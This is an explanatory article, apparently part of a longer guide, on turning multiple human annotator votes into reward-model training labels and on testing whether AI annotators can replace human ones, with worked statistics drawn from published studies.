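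Using every vote as its own training example leads to the same score gaps as soft labels, because the losses from three votes for A and one for B add up to four times the loss from a soft label of 0.75. But pairs with more votes then count for more, and the model trains on the same text several times, which can cause overfitting, as it did in OpenAI's first attempt to train on InstructGPT's rankings.

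Another way to use individual votes is to train on one vote per item in each pass through the data, then use the next vote in the following pass. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested this on image classification. With five votes per image, models trained this way predicted the human vote shares slightly better than models trained on soft labels (an error of 0.565 against 0.586). With all the votes, a similar method that drew a vote at random matched soft labels, and both did far better than majority labels. These models trained for 200 passes, but a reward model usually trains for one, so it would train on only one of the four votes for each item.

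### Discarding votes and pairs

The table shows the result of applying each of the six options to the two pairs. The filtering rules come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which drops pairs with less than 70 percent agreement, and from Nvidia's HelpSteer projects, which keep the three closest votes.

| Rule | A, A, A, B | A, A, B, B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A wins, with no limit on the gap | Random winner, or dropped |
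| Every vote as an example | Gap of 1.10 | Gap of 0 |
| Soft label | Gap of 1.10 | Gap of 0 |
| Discard pairs below 70 percent agreement | Kept as a win for A | Dropped |
| Discard the outlying vote | Usually a unanimous win for A | Dropped |
| Send to a senior reviewer | The reviewer's choice wins | The reviewer's choice wins |

The HelpSteer rule requires the strength of each vote. Suppose the first pair's votes are −2, −2, −1 and 2, where negative numbers favour A. The three votes closest to each other are −2, −2 and −1, so the project drops the vote for B, and the average of the rest rounds to −2, or "A is better". A pair that splits four people evenly is never used in reward model training, because the three closest votes always include both sides. If those three are more than two points apart, the project drops the pair. Otherwise they average close to zero, and Wang and colleagues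 leave the pair out of training.

Dropping the second pair also has a different effect from training on it with a label of 0.5. If A is much longer than B, a label of 0.5 is evidence against a general preference for length, and dropping the pair discards that evidence.

A senior reviewer is most useful on ties. If annotators err independently and are right 74 percent of the time, a three-to-one split already gives A an 89 percent chance of being the more popular response. A reviewer who prefers B should override the majority only if the reviewer is right more than 89 percent of the time. A doctor checking a dosage might be that accurate, but someone judging tone is unlikely to be. On an even split, the reviewer's opinion decides the label, so the project is in effect paying a senior reviewer's rate for one more vote.

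### What annotators disagree about

The best rule for combining votes depends partly on why annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref met this definition, as did 24 percent in HelpSteer2 with its dropped ratings restored. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

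The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Factual mistakes and other errors | 14% | 24% |
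| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table supports only a weaker claim, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6). Most pairs of answers also differ in length, so the researchers could nearly always explain a disagreement by length, even when an annotator had misread a response. Asking the same annotators to vote again would be a better way to tell preference from error.

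Still, errors in the responses were a factor in at most a quarter of the sampled disagreements. Even in those cases, two careful people can disagree about how much a small mistake matters.

### Reward models and disputed pairs

Ideally, a reward model should give two responses closer scores when annotators disagree about which is better than when they agree. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this. One of their models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. Even when most annotators considered the responses tied, the average gap was 0.86 points.

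Training a Bradley-Terry model on all the votes instead of majority labels didn't solve the problem. The model's average confidence in the higher-scored response fell from 79 to 67 percent even on MultiPref pairs with high agreement. Using small gaps between the two responses' scores to identify strongly disputed pairs didn't work any better either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all votes.

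A reward model can favour one answer in a pair even when annotators split evenly. An even split should push the gap between the two scores to zero, but the model has to predict the split from the text. If longer answers usually win, it will favour the longer answer even on a pair where length is what annotators disagree about.

A single score per response also cannot show whether a gap of zero means that nobody sees a difference or that half of people strongly prefer each response. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict both an average score and a variance for each response. This raised the detection score on MultiPref to 0.615 with no loss of accuracy in predicting votes. Such models are useful for choosing pairs to send to more annotators, but they would still flag many undisputed pairs.

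Variance models have a problem of their own, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out to fix. In these models, the share of people who prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where *r* is a response's average score, *s* is its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the first pair's 75 percent, the fraction must be 0.67. A gap of 0.67 with a combined spread of 1 fits, and so does a gap of 6.7 with a spread of 10. As with annotators' reliability, votes alone can't fix the scale.

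The proposed solution is to label each response by whether it passes a low bar for quality and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and a response has an 84 percent chance of passing the first and a 16 percent chance of passing the second. Its average quality is then 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the chances were 69 and 31 percent, the average would still be 0, but the standard deviation would be 2. The labels came from another reward model or from AI judges.

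Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on several datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known winners. The table gives their accuracy.

| Training method | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Variance model | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Variance model with quality bars, best version | 82.1% | 83.8% |

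The quality bars clearly helped, but they also brought in judgments from other, often stronger models. Without them, the variance model did about as well as the ordinary models, so much of the gain may come from the extra labels rather than from representing disagreement.

Majority and soft labels each won one comparison, but the models trained on them differed more in their predicted probabilities. On a second benchmark, the MultiPref model with majority labels had a mean squared error of 0.295, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50 percent. The soft-label model had an error of 0.236. The majority-label model also degraded quickly under PPO because of over-optimization, as did the variance model without quality bars. Fang and colleagues don't report this for soft labels. These tests used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so the result needs checking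 with people.

Another approach trains several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group pairwise calibrated. With four equally weighted models, three should score A higher on the first pair and two on the second. The method doesn't require a record of who cast which vote. It trains one model on the soft labels, finds where the predicted shares are still wrong, trains the next model on those errors, and then readjusts the weight given to each model.

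A small group of models can work because errors in the vote shares shrink as models are added. If we picked *k* annotators at random and copied each one's preferences perfectly, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4*k*), or about 0.03 with eight annotators. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always names a winner, and the gains tapered off at around six.

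That comparison uses a weak baseline, because a model that must name a winner is off by at least 0.5 on an evenly split pair, whereas a single Bradley-Terry model can predict exactly 50 percent. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that developers can train a separate chatbot on each reward model, then show users several answers or let them choose a version. A single reward model that rates A slightly higher will usually lead to a chatbot that gives everyone answers like A.

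### How many votes a soft label needs

If people are evenly divided on a pair, the share of votes for A has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four votes, 16 with ten and 7 with fifty.

Kohli (2026) measured the effect on training directly in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. The task was language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 3,113 items had 100 votes. Kohli trained models on soft labels from random subsets of 3 to 100 votes and compared them with a model trained on majority labels.

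The answer depended on the metric, as it did for evaluation in *Forest vs Tree*. One metric measured how closely the predicted shares matched human ones, and the other measured whether the model was more uncertain on items that divided people. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-vote soft labels was achieved with each number of votes.

| Votes per item | Matching human vote shares | Ranking items by disagreement |
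|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 votes were enough for the first purpose, and 20 to 50 for the second. An exploratory test on the safety of chatbot conversations showed a similar pattern. Soft labels made little difference to picking the most popular answer, even with 100 votes (77.8 percent accuracy against 76.9), and that gap could be due to chance.

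Kohli also tried label smoothing, which takes no extra work because it only makes every majority label less certain, for example 0.9 instead of 1. This brought the predicted shares closer to the human ones but didn't improve the ranking. Smoothing would give a four-to-nothing split and a three-to-one split the same label, so the model can't learn which items divide people.

Soft labels don't always teach a model to recognize disputed items either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that models trained on soft labels ranked disputed comments only slightly above unanimous ones. On the 0.5-to-1 detection scale, they beat a simple method based on word frequencies by 0.01 to 0.08.

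Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so these results don't show whether a project should buy 10 or 20 votes for every training pair or spend the same money on new pairs. A single vote is a soft label of 0 or 1, and across many similar pairs, single votes average out to the true share. Majority labels exaggerate the preference. If 74 percent of people prefer A, the right gap is 1.05, but a majority of three picks A 83 percent of the time, which pushes the gap towards 1.6. A project that wants realistic gaps can therefore train on single votes and save its many-vote pairs for testing whether the reward model has learned where people disagree.

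### Error or information

Nvidia's HelpSteer projects treat strong disagreement mainly as a fault in the data. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues excluded pairs with widely spread votes because the task was probably too subjective or some annotators had missed something important. Their main evidence is the quality of the resulting reward models. A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench. It scored 66.1 percent when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, and 73.9 percent when trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. Reward models later trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored about 10 points higher than earlier ones on two harder benchmarks.

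These are large gains, but the datasets also differed in their prompts, responses, guidelines and annotators. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of filtering, which would require training on the same data with and without the disputed votes. In the closest available test, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models either on combined labels or on all votes. The models trained on combined labels correctly predicted 66.3 percent of individual votes on MultiPref and 68.3 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8 and 67.8 percent for the models trained on all votes. With 500 test pairs in each dataset, these differences are too small to show which method is better.

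Filtering out disputed pairs also suits the benchmarks. RewardBench, for example, tests whether a reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one, or a refusal above a dangerous answer. A model can do well on such tests without having learned anything about pairs on which reasonable people differ. But after a chatbot is released, users still send it requests that lead to such disagreements, and a reward model trained without disputed pairs will still score the responses, perhaps confidently.

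The clearest objection to majority labels is that they underrepresent minority views. Suppose a fifth of annotators prefer B on some type of question and the rest prefer A. Single votes favour B 20 percent of the time, majorities of three 10 percent, and majorities of five 6 percent. If that fifth is a religious or regional minority, hiring more annotators per pair makes its view rarer in the labels. Soft labels preserve the 20 percent, but this alone doesn't protect the minority, because the reward model will still score A higher by about 1.4. The chatbot also has to use the information about disagreement, for example through an ensemble or by asking users what they prefer.

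There is less evidence of how much majority labels leave out in practice. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to each prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard a response that most people accepted. They give the example of when Malaysia became independent, which could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

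The figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The study does show that a losing response is often acceptable, which a win-or-lose label can't record.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest treating disagreement as noise when the answer is observable, such as how often a name appears in a document, and as information when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, though some of it still comes from mistakes. They also repeat a warning about aiming for high agreement. Researchers at UCLA defined violence on television so strictly that their coders agreed closely, but the definition put *America's Funniest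 Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A preference dataset usually contains both types of task, so one rule for all pairs is hard to defend. If four people split three to one over which code runs correctly, the project should run the code or ask a programmer, and use a hard label. If they split over whether a poem is too long, a soft label is more accurate, and removing the outlying vote would hide a real disagreement. If they split because the request was ambiguous, the best answer may be a third one that asks what the user meant. For safety, some developers set a policy, such as having the model refuse whenever any annotator thinks it should, because a majority may not include the people an answer could harm.

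The choice between majority and soft labels also depends on how they will be used. Majority labels are adequate for a model that only has to pick the more popular response, and for a test set where a clear winner makes scoring easier. Soft labels are better when training uses the size of the reward gap, as PPO does, or when developers want to know which answers will divide users. Either way, a project should store and release every vote, with the strength of the preference and an anonymous annotator number, so that others can combine the votes differently.

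## Checking AI annotators against cross-annotated human data

An AI annotator is a language model prompted to compare two responses. Developers often use one instead of crowdworkers because it costs far less. An annotator that matches human votes 65 percent of the time could be good or bad, depending on how often people agree with one another on the same pairs. Developers can measure that human agreement with cross-annotated data.

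### The four-vote test

The test extends leave-one-out agreement to the AI annotator. For each of AlpacaFarm's 648 cross-annotated pairs:

1. Set aside one of the four human votes and find the majority of the other three.
2. Compare that majority with the human vote set aside, and then with the AI annotator's vote.
3. Repeat for each of the other human votes, and average the two scores separately.

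The person and the AI annotator are therefore scored against the same majorities. Suppose the human votes are A, A, A, B. The majority of the remaining votes is A whichever vote is set aside, so an AI annotator that picks A scores 100 percent, while the four people average 75. If the votes are A, A, B, B, the AI annotator scores 50 percent whichever response it picks, and the people score 0. An AI annotator that reliably picks the more popular response can thus score higher than the people who voted.

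Dubois and colleagues created 13 AI annotators by varying the OpenAI model, the prompt format, the worked examples and the number of pairs in each request. This pool matched the human majority 65 percent of the time, as did a basic GPT-4 prompt, compared with 66 percent for a held-out person and 68 percent for the best single GPT-4 prompt. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 votes, compared with $300 for human annotators.

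*AlpacaEval* changed the GPT-4 prompt, partly to reduce the model's preference for longer outputs. The new evaluator scored 69.2 percent and people scored 65.7, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The GPT-4 results also come from the best of several prompts tested on the same pairs, so the real lead is probably smaller than 3.5 points.

### Why a higher score doesn't show better judgment

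Suppose again that all pairs are equally hard. The majority of three people is then the more popular response 83 percent of the time. An annotator that picks the more popular response with probability *q* gets a score of

$$S = 0.83q + 0.17(1-q)$$

A person's score of 65.7 percent corresponds to a *q* of about 74 percent, and GPT-4's score of 69.2 percent corresponds to about 79 percent. Even an AI annotator that always gave the population's majority answer would score only about 83 percent, because the majority of three votes often differs from the population's.

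At the other extreme, where people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 65.7 percent. GPT-4's score is some evidence that the real ceiling is higher.

GPT-4 could reach 79 percent without understanding the responses any better than a person does. A crowdworker who shares the majority's preferences exactly still loses points by misreading or clicking carelessly. GPT-4 makes fewer random errors, so it can have somewhat different preferences and still score higher. Inconsistency alone can lower a score. If a quarter of the 13-model pool's votes were flipped at random, its expected score would fall from 65 to about 58 percent, although its underlying preferences would be the same.

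Agreement between AI and human labels rises by a similar amount whether the majority vote is taken among people or among AI models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score similar to kappa. Using the majority of three people instead of individuals raised alpha by 0.08 on average, and using a majority of AI models raised it by 0.07. The paper cautions that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, because a majority can override a reasonable minority view.

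The test also rewards annotators for sharing common human mistakes. The *AlpacaEval* documentation warns that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy. An annotator would lose a point each time it caught a factual error that most people missed.

### AlpacaEval's "bias" and "variance"

*AlpacaEval* divides an AI annotator's errors into bias and variance, measured by running the annotator four times on each pair. Bias is how often the annotator's most common choice differs from the most common human choice. Variance is how often a single run differs from the majority of the other three. Runs can differ because the responses appear in a different order or because the model's output is partly random.

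| Annotator | Agreement with people | "Bias" | "Variance" | Cost per 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 evaluator | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% | $13.60 |
| People | 65.7% | 0% | 34.3% | $300 |
| Claude | 65.3% | 32.4% | 18.5% | $3.30 |
| Always pick the longer response | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% | $0 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4% | 34.1% | $0.80 |

Claude agreed with the human majority about as often as a person did, though for different reasons. Its usual choice often differed from people's, but it was much more consistent from run to run than people were with one another.

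In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's average and the true value, and variance is the estimate's average squared distance from its own average. AlpacaEval uses the most common choice instead of the average and counts mismatches instead of measuring distances. If 60 percent of people prefer response A and an AI annotator always picks it, its bias by AlpacaEval's measure is zero, given enough human votes. But the annotator's choices overestimate A's share of the vote by 40 percentage points.

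Human bias is zero by definition, because the most common human choice is compared with itself. It would still be zero if everyone chose the longer response without reading either. The human variance includes differences in taste between people, while GPT-4's variance covers only differences between repeated runs of one model.

The documentation notes that its bias figures are probably too high, since four votes don't always reveal what most people prefer. If all pairs are equally hard, an AI annotator that always chose the output most people prefer would still have a measured bias of 17 percent. By the same calculation, GPT-4's usual choice differs from most people's on about 17 percent of pairs, not the measured 28 percent.

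### Testing rankings and trained models

Developers often care more about which training method works best than about single votes. Dubois and colleagues therefore ran both training and evaluation twice, once with AI annotators and once with people. They also included existing models such as ChatGPT, for which only the evaluation differed.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. For the ten systems with both results, the rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours. A high correlation was fairly easy to reach because human win rates varied widely, from 6.5 percent for the original LLaMA model to 69.8 percent for GPT-4. Among the six methods the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94.

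AI annotators can rank methods correctly even when their win rates differ from people's. The AI annotators gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61.4 percent against the reference system, while people gave it 52.9 percent. A developer could therefore use the AI annotators to choose between methods, but not to estimate how often people would prefer ChatGPT.

Agreement on individual pairs doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Always picking the longer response matched the human majority almost as often as a person did, but in *AlpacaEval* the model ranking this produced had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking. Averaging hundreds of votes removes most random error but not a preference for length, which helps the same systems every time. *AlpacaEval* later adjusted win rates for length, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.98. *AlpacaEval*'s comparison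 with AlpacaFarm's human ranking covers only nine models, so small differences between annotators there mean little.

Training a model on the votes is a harder test. The model trained on human votes had a win rate of 55 percent, against 50 for single-prompt GPT-4 votes and 43 for the noisy pool. GPT-4 matched the human majority about as often as a person did, so random errors can't explain why its votes were less useful. GPT-4's own preferences probably held back the model trained on its votes. The human-trained model also had an advantage, because the people who judged it came from the same group of crowdworkers who supplied its training votes.

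Dubois and colleagues conclude that the best simulation of human annotators isn't the best source of training data. The noisy pool reproduced over-optimization and ranked methods well, but training on GPT-4's consistent votes produced a better model.

### Tests of newer models

AlpacaFarm's AI annotators date from 2023. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the four-vote test on 1,752 new pairs covering 11 kinds of task. People scored 67.0 percent and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 66.2 percent. The model scored 67.9 percent when it was also given a human-written answer to the same prompt. Always choosing the longer response scored 43.1 percent, so a preference for longer responses can't explain these results.

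The model scored 68.0 percent on summaries, where people scored 63.4, but 66.8 percent on questions about numerical data, where people scored 74.3. Adding the human-written answer raised the model's score on those questions to 73.8.

Comparisons that don't follow the four-vote design can exaggerate an AI annotator's lead over people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge choosing the more persuasive of two arguments matched the human majority on 72 percent of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56 percent of the time. But a majority is easier to match than an individual. If three people formed each majority and all pairs were equally hard, another person would match the majority about 59 percent of the time and an ideal annotator about 75 percent. The AI judge's lead would then be 13 points instead of 16, which is still large.

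Using several AI annotators helps less than using several people if the AI annotators make many of the same errors. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight AI judges choose between responses containing advertisements, with ties allowed. Their majority vote matched the human label only about half the time, less often than a single small model trained on human preferences.

### Rules for replacing a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a pass-or-fail test that requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks, item by item, whether that person or the AI annotator matches more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both. Because the AI annotator is cheaper, it also gets an allowance of 10 percentage points against crowdworkers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against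 experts. It passes if, with this allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the people.

An annotator that always gives the majority vote gets a perfect score on the comparison behind this test, because it never does worse than the person left out. Suppose three people vote A, A, B and the AI annotator picks A. If the test leaves out the person who chose B, the AI annotator matches both remaining people and that person matches neither. If it leaves out someone who chose A, the AI annotator and that person each match one of the remaining two, so they tie. The AI annotator never represents the person who chose B, and this doesn't lower its score.

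None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues evaluated passed the test on expert comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. This is weak evidence that the models were worse than the experts. The data had only 120 items with about two experts each, so the test usually compared the model and the expert with just one other expert's vote.

The test also requires the same people to judge many of the same items, which large annotation projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the AI annotator's label. The AI annotator passes if the labels agree nearly as well after the replacement as before. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most 10 percent, and the test requires 95 percent confidence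 that the rise stays within that limit.

On MultiPref, people's alpha was 0.28, so their disagreement was 0.72 and the mixed panel's alpha was allowed to fall by up to 0.072. Replacing one person with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while replacing one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Two of the three pairs of annotators in each mixed panel include the AI, so its agreement with a person was roughly 0.36 for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

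With the default prompting method, AI annotators passed in 71 of 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They passed in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best method, though trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The outcome depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on star ratings for restaurant reviews and none passing on the persuasiveness of arguments. About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass.

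The test replaces only one vote per pair, so passing it doesn't show that an AI model can replace all of a project's annotators. If one model did, every label would reflect that model's preferences. When people barely agree, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. For two-way choices, AlpacaFarm's pairwise agreement of 61 to 66 percent corresponds to an alpha of about 0.22 to 0.31, just above this minimum.

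A model can also pass overall while failing to match some groups. On a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx annotators. Some failures are likely by chance across 13 separate tests, so this result is a reason to collect more votes from that group before drawing a conclusion.

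### Combining human and AI votes

For evaluation, a project can have an AI annotator judge every prompt and people judge a random sample. It can then correct the human win rate for the luck of the sample:

$$\hat{w} = h + \lambda\,(a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *h* is the human win rate on the sample, the two *a* terms are the AI annotator's win rates on all prompts and on the sample, and λ is the weight given to the correction. If the AI annotator's win rate for the new system is lower on the sample than on all prompts, the sample was probably unfavourable, and the formula raises the estimate.

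Adding AI votes saves few human votes. If all pairs are equally hard, AlpacaEval's GPT-4 evaluator would match one person's vote about 64 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.28. With many more AI votes than human ones, the best choice of λ reduces the number of human votes needed by the square of that correlation, or about 8 percent. The reduction is small because individual human votes vary so much that even an excellent AI annotator can't predict them well. Using AI votes alone is far cheaper, but it leaves errors like the 8.5-point overestimate for ChatGPT uncorrected.

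For training, a project can send some pairs to people and the rest to an AI annotator. Omar and colleagues trace MultiPref to a 2025 paper by Lester James Miranda and colleagues on learning to route pairs in this way. Sending a pair to people is most useful when people agree on the answer and the AI annotator gets it wrong. Pairs that divide people are poor candidates, because paying for a human vote won't settle them. The results from *HREF* suggest starting with the AI annotator for summaries and people for questions about numerical data.

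*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and AI votes on a much larger scale. People verify a relatively small set of pairs, and a reward model trained on AI labels predicts their choices. The system then retrieves eight similar unverified pairs for each pair the model got wrong, but only two for a pair it got right with 75 percent confidence. AI annotators label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. After eight rounds, the process continues without people, using reward models to decide which existing labels to keep and which to send to AI annotators. About 26 million of 40 million pairs passed.

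The reward model kept improving as the team added more curated pairs, which did not happen with the 12 million uncurated pairs. In a test of a single round, filtering pairs with AI annotators alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering with people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI annotators similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from AI annotators alone. *PrivacyAlign* found that human annotations in the prompt also made four recent AI judges agree more with one another, though this may be partly because they all saw the same annotations.

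The gain from human annotation depended heavily on the tools and instructions annotators had. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. That could be chance, since reward models trained on the three sets of pairs in the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed. It rose to 3.2 points when they also followed the full protocol, which required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code.
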